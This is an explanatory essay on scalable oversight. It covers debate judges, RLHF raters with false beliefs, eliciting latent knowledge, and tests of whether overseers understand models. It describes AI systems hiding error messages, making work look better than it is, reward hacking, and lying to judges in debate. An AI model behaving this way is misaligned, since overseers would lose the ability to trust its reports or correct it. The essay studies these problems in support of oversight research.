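In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers to an expert-level question, look for the source of their disagreement, and may change their answers. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

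This gain could come entirely from the judge deferring to the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge will nearly always accept an answer on which the models agree, and prove that accuracy then depends mainly on the models. If the two models agreed on the right answer in 50% of cases, agreed on the wrong one in 30%, and still disagreed in 20%, a judge could score 60% by accepting every agreed answer and guessing at random on the rest. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest. The method may be a good way to get answers from honest models, but a judge like this would not catch dishonest ones.

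### Guessing which side the model believes

Assigning sides doesn't fully prevent deference if the judge can tell which side the model would have chosen. If a model is right on 84% of questions when asked directly, a judge who could always tell which answer the model believed, and picked it, would score 84% in a debate or an assigned consultancy without knowing the subject. If the judge guessed the model's belief correctly 80% of the time, regardless of whether that belief was right, the score would be 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%. This is a version of the implicit consultancy that Recchia and colleagues warn about.

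Judges seem to notice how a model argues when it is wrong. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants were much harder to catch and fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could be sure its answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant might never remove all doubt. This skill would help little against a better liar, or a model that sincerely believes its wrong answer.

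Some clues have nothing to do with the arguments. Dishonest debaters often take longer to write, so Michael and colleagues showed judges the latest speeches only after both debaters had finished. The word limits and reversed order in Khan and colleagues' experiment served a similar purpose.

Researchers can control for style by applying the same style to each side in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with AI-written debates about detective stories. They rewrote either the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect, adding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early emphasis meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Among 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers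 had selected rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical use of these styles might have less effect. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single style.

To find out whether judges are guessing the model's own answer, researchers can look separately at questions that the model gets wrong when asked directly. On these questions, a judge who looks for sincerity will tend to pick the wrong answer and score below 50%, while one who follows the arguments may still do well.

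In Kenton and colleagues' analysis of open debate, judges did better when the model's own answer was right than when it was wrong. The judges may have been responding to the model's sincerity, or the questions it got wrong may just have been harder. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking judges which answer they think the model would give and checking whether their verdicts match. They would need to ask only some of the judges, because the question itself might encourage judges to guess the model's answer.

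Judges can also use checks that don't depend on how the model argues. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organizer tests a model's schedule for conflicts by picking a requirement at random and checking it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of 20 requirements, each check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a conflict. Such checks are ideal when they exist, but many questions can't be broken into parts a non-expert could verify.

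### Rewarding a model for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight protocol. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually choose the right answer, OpenTrust would be more accurate than many real protocols, even though it involves no oversight.

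They propose to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after the model argues for it. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model argues for that one instead. The *agent score difference* is:

agent score difference = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The judge would believe the model whatever it said, so the model would have no incentive to tell the truth.

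Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the model, apparently because the model could mislead the judge during their conversation. The researchers had to tell the models when to argue for the wrong answer, so the results depend on how well an obedient model can imitate one that is trying to deceive.

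To test whether a protocol produces more honest models, researchers have to train models with it. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate leads to less *reward hacking* than standard training on an AI judge's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended.

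### Debate against open consultancy with human judges

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared debate with open consultancy using human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates by Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model though no longer a leading one, but compared debate with assigned rather than open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy but only AI judges. In 2024, Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy with a trained model would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY.

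One obstacle is the number of judgments required. Suppose judges catch 30% of a model's errors in open consultancy and 50% in debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 90 wrong answers from the model under each protocol. If the model were right 95% of the time, getting that many would take about 1,800 judgments per protocol. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies in total, over about seven months.

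Judging a selection of answers that contains more errors would take less work, and the errors would still be the model's own. But as a commenter on Roger's post noted, focusing on errors brings the odds that the model is correct back towards 50/50, as in assigned consultancy.

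## Feedback from raters who are unsure what the model did

In a debate experiment, researchers check the judge's verdicts against an answer key. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses human ratings in place of a key. People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. A rating depends on what the rater believes the model did and on how good the rater thinks that behavior is. If developers don't separate the two, they can mistake a rater's false belief about what the model did for an unusual preference.

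### Same values, opposite ratings

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose an installation fails, the assistant hides the error, and two raters see a log with no errors in it. Both would give a working installation 4 points, a hidden failure −4, and an openly reported failure −1. Anna is 90% sure that the installation worked, while Ben thinks there is only a 20% chance that it did. If they rate by expected value, their scores are:

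Anna: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2

Ben: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.4

A training method that ignores what the raters believe treats both scores as ratings of what really happened. Anna then seems to like hidden failures and Ben seems to dislike them, and their average score is +0.4. An openly reported failure would get −1 from both. Training on these averages would teach the assistant to hide its errors, which both raters consider the worst outcome.

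If researchers know how confident each rater was, and that both raters value the outcomes equally, they can treat the scores as two equations in two unknowns and recover the 4 for a working installation and the −4 for a hidden failure. But if both raters had been 90% sure that the installation worked, the equations would be identical, and many pairs of values would fit, including 3.5 for a working installation and +0.5 for a hidden failure.

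Lang and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, the best-scoring behavior is whatever looks best to the rater. If that behavior isn't what the rater wants, the model must be making its work look better than it is, giving up some real performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, because they could then give correct feedback without seeing the log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

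### Working back from ratings to values

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose applying each rating to the behavior the rater thought they saw. In an early experiment, an AI learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand got good ratings for putting the hand in front of the ball, because this sometimes looked like a grasp on video. If developers know the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that the rater values grasping and reward that instead.

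The 2024 paper had represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré think people are more likely to judge behavior by its features, such as whether code is simple or has a security flaw. Their *human belief model* specifies which features matter to the rater, how strongly each is present in anything the AI might do, how strongly the rater believes each is present in what they see, and any known limits on the rater's values. Let *r* be the value the rater places on a feature. Then, adding over all features:

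true value of a behavior = sum of (actual strength × *r*)

rating = sum of (believed strength × *r*)

The same values appear in both equations. Researchers who know the ratings and the beliefs can solve the second equation for the values and use them in the first.

In one of the paper's examples, a rater scores four blocks of code, and the features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that the rater misses. Suppose it gets 2 points, and the other three ratings imply that validity alone is worth 2 points. With the belief model, researchers can see that the ratings give no evidence of how the rater values vulnerabilities, because the rater never believed there was one. Values that reward vulnerabilities would fit the ratings as well as values that penalize them. If researchers ignored the rater's beliefs, they would conclude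 that the rater doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, also valid, with a vulnerability that the rater notices. If the rater gives it −3, a vulnerability must be worth −5. Researchers can then mark down the earlier block too, even though the rater still thinks it is safe.

The *ambiguity* is everything about the true values of behaviors that the ratings leave open. If *B* is the matrix of believed features and *F* the matrix of actual features, the ambiguity consists of all *Fd* where *d* is an allowed change in the rater's values and *Bd* = 0. Such a change leaves every rating the same but may alter what the AI should do. The ambiguity is zero if researchers can build the actual features of every possible behavior by scaling and adding the sets of features the rater believed were present. Raters therefore don't have to notice every flaw, but they must notice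 each kind sometimes, unless researchers already know something about their values. For example, ratings of three stories may not reveal how much a child likes each of four features, but they can if researchers know that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary stories.

### When the rater's exact beliefs are unknown

Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to a rater. Lang and Forré prove that researchers can use a substitute belief model if it *covers* the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the rater might have, some setting of the substitute produces the same ratings and the same true values. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, every setting that fits the ratings gives the correct value of every behavior. But such a substitute is never less ambiguous than the true model, and may be more so.

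For example, suppose a hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid from below, so can't tell the upper row from the lower one, and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A substitute that lists every position separately works if it gives mirrored and rotated positions the same value. Without that restriction, it could give +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. These values would cancel in every rating, so the ratings couldn't rule them out.

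The proofs of these results rest on strong assumptions, including that values add up across features and that the substitute covers the true model exactly. Lang and Forré's method for building the substitute is only a proposal. It would use a capable language model's internal activity as the features. One version of the model would read everything the AI did, and another would read what the rater saw and understand it as the rater does. Researchers would fit a linear function that predicts the ratings from the rater-like version's activity, then apply the same function to the fully informed version's activity.

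Lang and Forré suggest making the rater-like version by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable checkpoint from its training. If the rater lacks only information, hiding the same information from the model might be enough. They consider this step the most precarious part of the proposal and recommend testing it on simulated raters with known beliefs. No direct test seems to have appeared by December 2026, although small experiments in the 2024 paper showed that accounting for a rater's known beliefs can improve training.

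Indirect evidence on the prompting idea is discouraging. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to simulate 391 people who had revised their opinions after reading Reddit comments. None of the models reproduced people's initial opinions, and none reproduced their revisions when it started from opinions it had generated itself. Giving the models demographic and personality profiles had no consistent effect. Opinions on discussion topics differ from beliefs about what an AI did, and the proposal depends on a model's internal activity rather than its answers. Still, asking at least some raters what they think the AI did would probably be safer than having a model guess.

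### Reporting the truth or predicting the label

An overseer who is asked what a model will say may instead answer with what they believe is true. A model trained on human labels can do the reverse, predicting what people would say when it is asked what is true.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the AI may need to account for this to predict the video correctly, but a person watching the video might see nothing wrong. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on people's answers. The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which reports what the model has inferred about the vault, or a *human simulator*, which reports what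 a person would conclude from the video.

Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, and the model's internal state contains the correct answer for all of them. The table shows how many of the people's labels each reporter would match.

| Training labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, including 20 mistakes | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The 20 mistaken cases removed | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 |
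| The 20 mistakes corrected | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |

The 980 cases that people get right can't distinguish the two reporters, just as a story about a character with a true belief can't test whether a child understands beliefs. Only the 20 cases that people get wrong can distinguish them, and those cases favor the direct translator only if someone corrects the labels. An error-balanced test set can't replace these cases, because it collects the model's mistakes rather than people's.

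Only someone who knows more than the labeller can correct a label. Researchers can arrange this by hiding information from the labellers, but a model might then learn to predict what a better-informed person would say. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault and label the result, while others see only the video and the actions. If the tamperer exploits one of 100 software flaws, an observer may not think of that flaw, but a reporter could match the tamperer's label by simulating an observer who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter could then simulate those better-educated people, and the model might still know things that they don't.

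Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples are good reasons not to rely on a method, but they don't indicate how often it would fail.

### Favoring the truthful reporter

To reduce the damage from mistaken labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. They are fairly optimistic about this. But even with perfect labels, the direct translator would only score as well as the alternative, so they also look for ways to make training favor the direct translator.

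Penalizing complex reporters might work, because a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But translation also gets more complex as the AI's picture of the world grows, and it could eventually become more complex than human simulation. Another idea is to reward answers that vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could get around this by choosing at random among explanations a person would find consistent with the video.

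Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, any model that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models. For example, if an engineer labels every program in the training data correctly but would miss a subtler bug later, the labels don't determine whether the model will report that bug.

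The theorems don't establish how likely this is, and real models aren't optimal. Friedl and colleagues also don't rule out methods that look inside a model instead of judging only its behavior. They distinguish honesty (reporting what the model thinks most likely) from truthfulness (being right). An honest model can be mistaken, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that a model is simulating people.

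### Experiments with mistaken feedback

In practice, models don't copy every mistake in their training labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which stronger models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some but not all of the weaker models' errors. Harris and colleagues tried to reduce this copying by describing the evaluator's weaknesses in each training prompt, then describing a better evaluator when they used the model.

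A small open-weight model was trained to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. With accurate descriptions of the evaluator, the trained model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers when told that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. Without descriptions it accepted 47.9%, and with shuffled descriptions 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't help.

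The result is promising but fragile, since three of the nine training runs failed. The problem was also easier than the one in the vault. Whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, a truthful answer earned more, so the training data included cases that favored truthful answers. The researchers also knew exactly how the evaluator went wrong, whereas developers can't describe mistakes they don't know about.

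Asking a model for its own probabilities may reveal a lot about what it believes. For the best models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief estimated from many responses. But a human simulator could pass this test by basing all its responses on what people would think.

Researchers can also look for the truth in a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, in which probes recovered correct answers even when the model's outputs were wrong. This is good evidence that a model can contain the right answer without giving it. However, a probe trained on human labels can also predict what people would say, and researchers would again need to check for this using cases that people get wrong.

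## When a correct prediction shows understanding of the model

A reporter can match human labels by giving true answers or by imitating the people who wrote the labels. Similarly, an overseer who predicts most of a model's outputs may understand the model or may have found an easier way to make the same predictions.

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because, in their view, it indicates that a person understands why a model gives the outputs it does. This conclusion follows only if researchers can rule out the easier ways. The argument needs four premises:

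1. The person predicts more of the model's outputs than they would by giving their own answers.
2. The extra success doesn't come from making the same mistakes as the model.
3. It doesn't depend on having memorized the model's past outputs, or on one surface feature that happens to go with them.
4. It continues when the inputs change in new ways, or when the model itself changes.

If all four are true, understanding is the best explanation left, though they don't prove it.

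Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, say that to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which makes prediction possible. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. Rewriting the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but only Kepler's laws help predict where a planet will be on a date the records don't cover. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise requires that successful predictions come from an underlying model that tracks the real system.

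Queloz and Beckmann point out that we usually see only a small part of anyone's past performance, mostly in routine conditions, so it is a poor guide to how they will cope with something new. A hospital may have a year of evidence that an overseer can predict its model, but it also needs to know whether the overseer can still do so when the patients change.

### Four predictors

Suppose a geography model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. A geography expert who has never seen the model can predict those 990 answers by answering the questions correctly. An engineer who knows exactly why the model gives each answer can predict at most ten more. With so few errors in the test, even the engineer's score is hardly evidence of understanding the model.

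Now suppose another model makes 40 errors, many of them because it treats cities with colder winters as further north. One person believes the same thing about cities and predicts 24 of the errors by giving their own answers. A second person knows the right answers but has noticed the model's habit, and also predicts 24. Both beat any expert who relies on the own-answer strategy, but only the second has shown any knowledge of the model. Researchers can tell them apart by asking for their own answers first, because only the second person predicted answers they disagreed with. (The first person might also know that the model thinks about climate as they do. That would be real knowledge of the model, but their predictions couldn't show it.)

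A third predictor has a file of the model's answers to a million questions. This person will be right about every question in the file but can only guess at the others, so new questions are enough to expose the method. Reliance on surface features is harder to detect because it also works on new questions, as long as the feature and the output keep occurring together.

The fourth predictor knows how the system works but can't calculate what it will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) built an algorithm that scores social media posts. Its formula divides the number of words like "you" by the number of words like "I", multiplies by ten, then adds the average word length and the number of punctuation marks. Someone who knew this formula but had only a few seconds to look at two long posts might often be wrong about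 which would rank higher. But they would know that changing every "I" to "you" would raise a post's score and that doubling its likes wouldn't affect it. A low score at predicting individual outputs is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't understand a system.

### Two AIs that behave alike until something changes

An observer can predict an AI perfectly in ordinary use and still be unable to say what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works on its current patients and always picks the one it expects to work better. The patients' blood pressure also affects the outcome.

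Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI could have either of two sets of beliefs about these patients, and both fit everything the observer has seen. The table, calculated from the example, shows the share of patients the AI would expect to do well.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
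| With the second drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% | A |

Among current patients, 40% already have good blood pressure. Half of them do well with A, and all do well with B. The two sets of beliefs differ only about the other 60%, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. Under the first set of beliefs, two-thirds of that 60% would do well with B and none with A. Under the second, all would do well with A and none with B. The observer knows the AI's goal, and the AI is competent, but the observer can't tell from its past choices which treatment it will now prefer.

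Observers can predict more when the new situation was already common. If 90% of current patients had good blood pressure and responded in the same way, B would work for at least 90% of patients on the second drug and A for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one of its options and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

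These limits apply to an observer who sees only the AI's behavior and its results. Someone who also knew what the AI believed about blood pressure could predict its choice. Correct predictions on ordinary inputs can't show that a predictor has this knowledge, so researchers have to test changed inputs separately.

### Predicting how a feed ranks posts

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people and assigned about 50 to each of 25 feed-ranking algorithms. Participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with posts the algorithm ranked highly at the top and some it ranked very low at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They practiced choosing which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback on each choice, and then took a test without feedback, in which guessing would be right half the time.

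The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's concept had three properties. It had to be *available*, meaning that it comes easily to mind, as a post's likes do, unlike its commas. It had to be *compact*, meaning that people could think of it as a single idea. And it had to be *aligned*, meaning that people who applied it themselves would get the same results as the algorithm.

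Five of the algorithms had all three properties, and people predicted them with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 54% for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the 20, so the groups did not overlap. Technical complexity mattered much less. People did well with an algorithm that used GPT-4o to rate writing quality, but did little better than guessing with one that just counted first-person pronouns.

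Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers rated each description. Only 133 people, or 11%, gave a description that matched the real algorithm strongly or completely, and 125 of them had been assigned one of the five predictable algorithms. About half of the people assigned to those five therefore worked out what the algorithm did. People whose descriptions matched completely had 97.5% accuracy, compared with 90% for those with a strong match and 55% for those whose descriptions were completely wrong.

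However, about 100 people (8% of all participants) scored at least 80% although their description matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Even if all 133 people with a good description also scored that high, about four in ten high scorers would have had a poor one. A high score was therefore fairly weak evidence that someone had worked out the algorithm.

Many of these people had probably found a feature that correlated with the one their algorithm used. One participant scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words first, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, were almost always right because they ranked posts lower if the posts were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

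The choice of test items made this easier. Each pair contained one post that the algorithm ranked very high and one that it ranked very low, and such posts tend to differ in many ways. In every pair for the algorithm that ranked by likes, the post with more likes also had more retweets, replies and views. A participant who wrongly thought the algorithm ranked by retweets could therefore get a perfect score. To expose this mistake, the researchers would have needed posts with many likes and few retweets.

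Still, someone who says "retweets" when the answer is "likes" is much closer to the truth than someone who relies on the number of words. People may also respond to features they can't put into words, so a poor description doesn't prove they understood nothing.

An AI overseer might describe another model well without being able to predict it, even though good descriptions and good predictions tended to go together among people. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems can more easily have some of the abilities we associate with understanding without the others, because separate internal mechanisms may support them. It cites a model that could explain a rhyme scheme and say that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", but couldn't reliably follow the scheme when writing. Researchers should therefore test an overseer on both description and prediction.

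### Is an aligned algorithm one that people understand?

A participant who realizes that an algorithm ranks posts by writing quality still has to predict which of two posts it would rank higher. Participants could not see GPT-4o's ratings, so they had to judge the writing themselves, which is the own-answer strategy. An "aligned" algorithm is one for which this strategy works.

But participants first had to discover how the algorithm ranked posts. Someone who learns that a feed ranks posts by writing quality, rather than by likes or political leaning, has learned something important about it. In a geography quiz, everyone already knows that the model is supposed to name the right city, so participants have nothing comparable to discover. The same strategy can therefore be evidence of more understanding in the feed experiment than in the quiz.

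How much understanding a correct prediction shows depends on what people would have guessed without seeing the feed. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement, 44% still thought it used them. Someone who expected this could have predicted the ranking by likes before seeing any posts. None of the 25 conditions tested people who had seen no feed, so it isn't clear how much of the 85% came from learning. This matters most for concepts that people expect to find in a feed, which are also the ones that count as available.

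Knowing the concept doesn't help a participant predict the algorithm's mistakes either. If a participant and the algorithm agree about writing quality on 90% of pairs, the participant will score 90% and be wrong on every pair where they disagree. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would need to change to cover error prediction, because detecting errors often requires knowing how a system works inside.

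### Assuming that the model will do what makes sense

The own-answer strategy has a respectable defense. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how someone could predict a chess computer's moves. One could use the laws of physics (the *physical stance*) or knowledge of the program (the *design stance*), but the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict in practice by either method. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it.

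In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behavior that he calls the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On his view, any system whose behavior people can reliably predict this way across a wide range of cases really does have beliefs.

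This goes further than the own-answer strategy because the predictor must consider what information the model has. To predict the geography model's answer, an overseer would ask what a rational reader would conclude from its training data, which may cover New York's winters more than its latitude. The overseer might then predict "New York" while knowing that Rome is correct, much as a child who passes the false-belief test predicts that someone will look in the wrong place. The own-answer strategy is the special case in which the predictor assumes that the model believes whatever the predictor believes.

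Dennett shows the power of the intentional stance by imagining a contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They hear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation that includes every time the car brakes. Unless the Martian also sees the husband as someone with beliefs and desires, it will miss a real pattern, because many other routes and shops would have led to the same result.

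A defender of the own-answer strategy could say the same about an expert who predicts the answers of an accurate geography model. The expert relies on the model being good at geography, which is important and could have been false. But this is only one fact about the model. 95 correct predictions would reflect 95 facts about geography and this one about the model.

The test doesn't even measure whether the expert knows that the model is competent. An expert who knows this will predict the right answers, but if the model guessed at random, the expert could do no better than to predict the same answers. Only the expert's confidence should differ, so researchers who want to give credit for knowing that a model is competent should ask for probabilities.

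Dennett also requires a prediction to tell us something we didn't already know. One could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already.

There is good evidence that the intentional stance helps predict what current language models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, researchers gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient should have a kidney test, whether a player in a party game was the secret "werewolf", and which way a social science experiment turned out. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses to a case and used that number to predict its other responses.

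For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers tested a new area or framed the decision in a way they hadn't used to fit their method, such as a bet. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, especially after such changes. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from its own responses, so the method didn't depend on anyone knowing the right answers.

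These beliefs are less stable than a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context can easily alter what a language model seems to believe, and that models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In the belief experiments, two models considered the same case several times, each time writing out their reasoning before giving a probability. About half of the variation in their answers came from differences in that reasoning. An overseer who takes the intentional stance should therefore attribute beliefs to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

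The intentional stance is also of limited use for finding faults. In his 1971 paper, Dennett acknowledges that its predictions fail when the machine has a design flaw. He recommends the intentional stance for the machine's opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it. An overseer looking for errors is more like the redesigner and the repairer than the opponent.

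### Predicting the win without the moves

Dennett mentions that a prediction might also fail because the predictor is worse at chess than the computer. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this case by imagining the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their skill levels apart, so in any position he would predict that either player will make the best move he himself can find. But he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city may have no idea which way a friend will turn at each junction, yet be confident that the friend will get them to the airport.

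*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how we become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the result as the program becomes more capable than we are. The name comes from that of the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move made by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves and what the moves were meant to achieve, but couldn't foresee the moves themselves.

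The entry adds a thought experiment. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, someone estimates the probability of every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The person would make the same predictions for either program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to play much better. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the person had considered, while one by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. A test that scored only the predicted moves would not measure any of this knowledge.

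The same problem affects tests of overseers. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and two overseers know equally little about how it works. One would answer 90% of the questions correctly and the other 55%. Each predicts that the model will give the answer they would choose themselves. If their errors are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options, the first will predict about 86% of the model's answers correctly and the second about 53%. The whole difference comes from subject knowledge. Predicting individual answers is therefore an unfair test of how well people know a model that is more capable than they are, at least on questions they can't answer themselves.

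One can instead ask an overseer which results they expect, and with what probability, or ask what the model won't do. Dennett notes in *True Believers* that the intentional stance narrows the many legal moves in a typical chess position to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. He also thinks one can be confident that a particular stock trader won't buy shares in utilities today, even without knowing what the trader will buy. For safety, ruling out the dangerous actions may be enough. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who approves the design of a more capable agent has to do so without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

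But people can also predict a result without understanding what produces it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can predict from Kasparov's record that he will win. The visitor knows why the friend is driving to the airport, so if the airline cancelled the flight, the visitor would expect the friend to turn around. Someone who knew only that the last ten journeys had ended at the airport would still expect this one to end there. Researchers therefore need to change the circumstances when they test predictions of results, too.

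Results can also be hard to check. Any chess player can see who has won, but a patient who follows a model's advice and recovers might have recovered anyway. If an overseer can't tell whether a model has achieved its goal, predicting that it will succeed is not a very useful test.

### Tests that would tell predictors apart

Suppose an overseer thinks that a geography model judges how far north a city is by how cold its winters are. Researchers could ask the overseer to predict which new questions the model will get wrong. If the overseer is right, the model should say that Montreal is further north than Paris, which is false. It should compare Oslo and Rome correctly, because Oslo is both colder and further north.

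Overall accuracy can hide success on this test. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 new two-option questions. The overseer predicts an error on 60 of them, and 30 of those predictions are right. The overseer predicts the correct answer to all the others. Someone choosing 60 questions at random would find about three errors. Yet the overseer's overall accuracy is 95%, the same as for an expert who predicts the correct answer every time, because the 30 errors found are offset by 30 false alarms. Researchers should therefore report errors found and false alarms separately. They should also compare the overseer with someone who picks the 60 hardest questions, and check that the overseer doesn't believe the wrong answers they predict.

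Another test is to ask how a particular change to the input will affect the model's answer. The researchers could add a sentence to the question about Paris and Montreal explaining that the Atlantic keeps Paris warm in winter. If the model relies on climate, it should choose Paris more often. If it has memorized the wrong latitude for Montreal, the sentence should make less difference. The right answer is Paris in both versions, so knowing geography isn't enough to predict whether the model's answer will change.

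Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with edited prompts was a test of this kind, and it included edits that made little or no difference. Without such edits, a predictor could succeed by expecting every change to matter. In a feed experiment, researchers could change a post's likes but not its retweets, which would identify people who had the wrong feature in mind.

In the most demanding test, the overseer predicts how retraining will change the model. Suppose the developers plan to train it on the latitudes of 500 European cities. Beforehand, the overseer predicts which of its errors will disappear, which will remain, and whether it will make new ones. Someone who shares the model's misconception has no reason to expect their own answers to change in the same way, and a file of the model's old outputs will be out of date. Developers update their models often, so researchers could collect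 these predictions without arranging special training.

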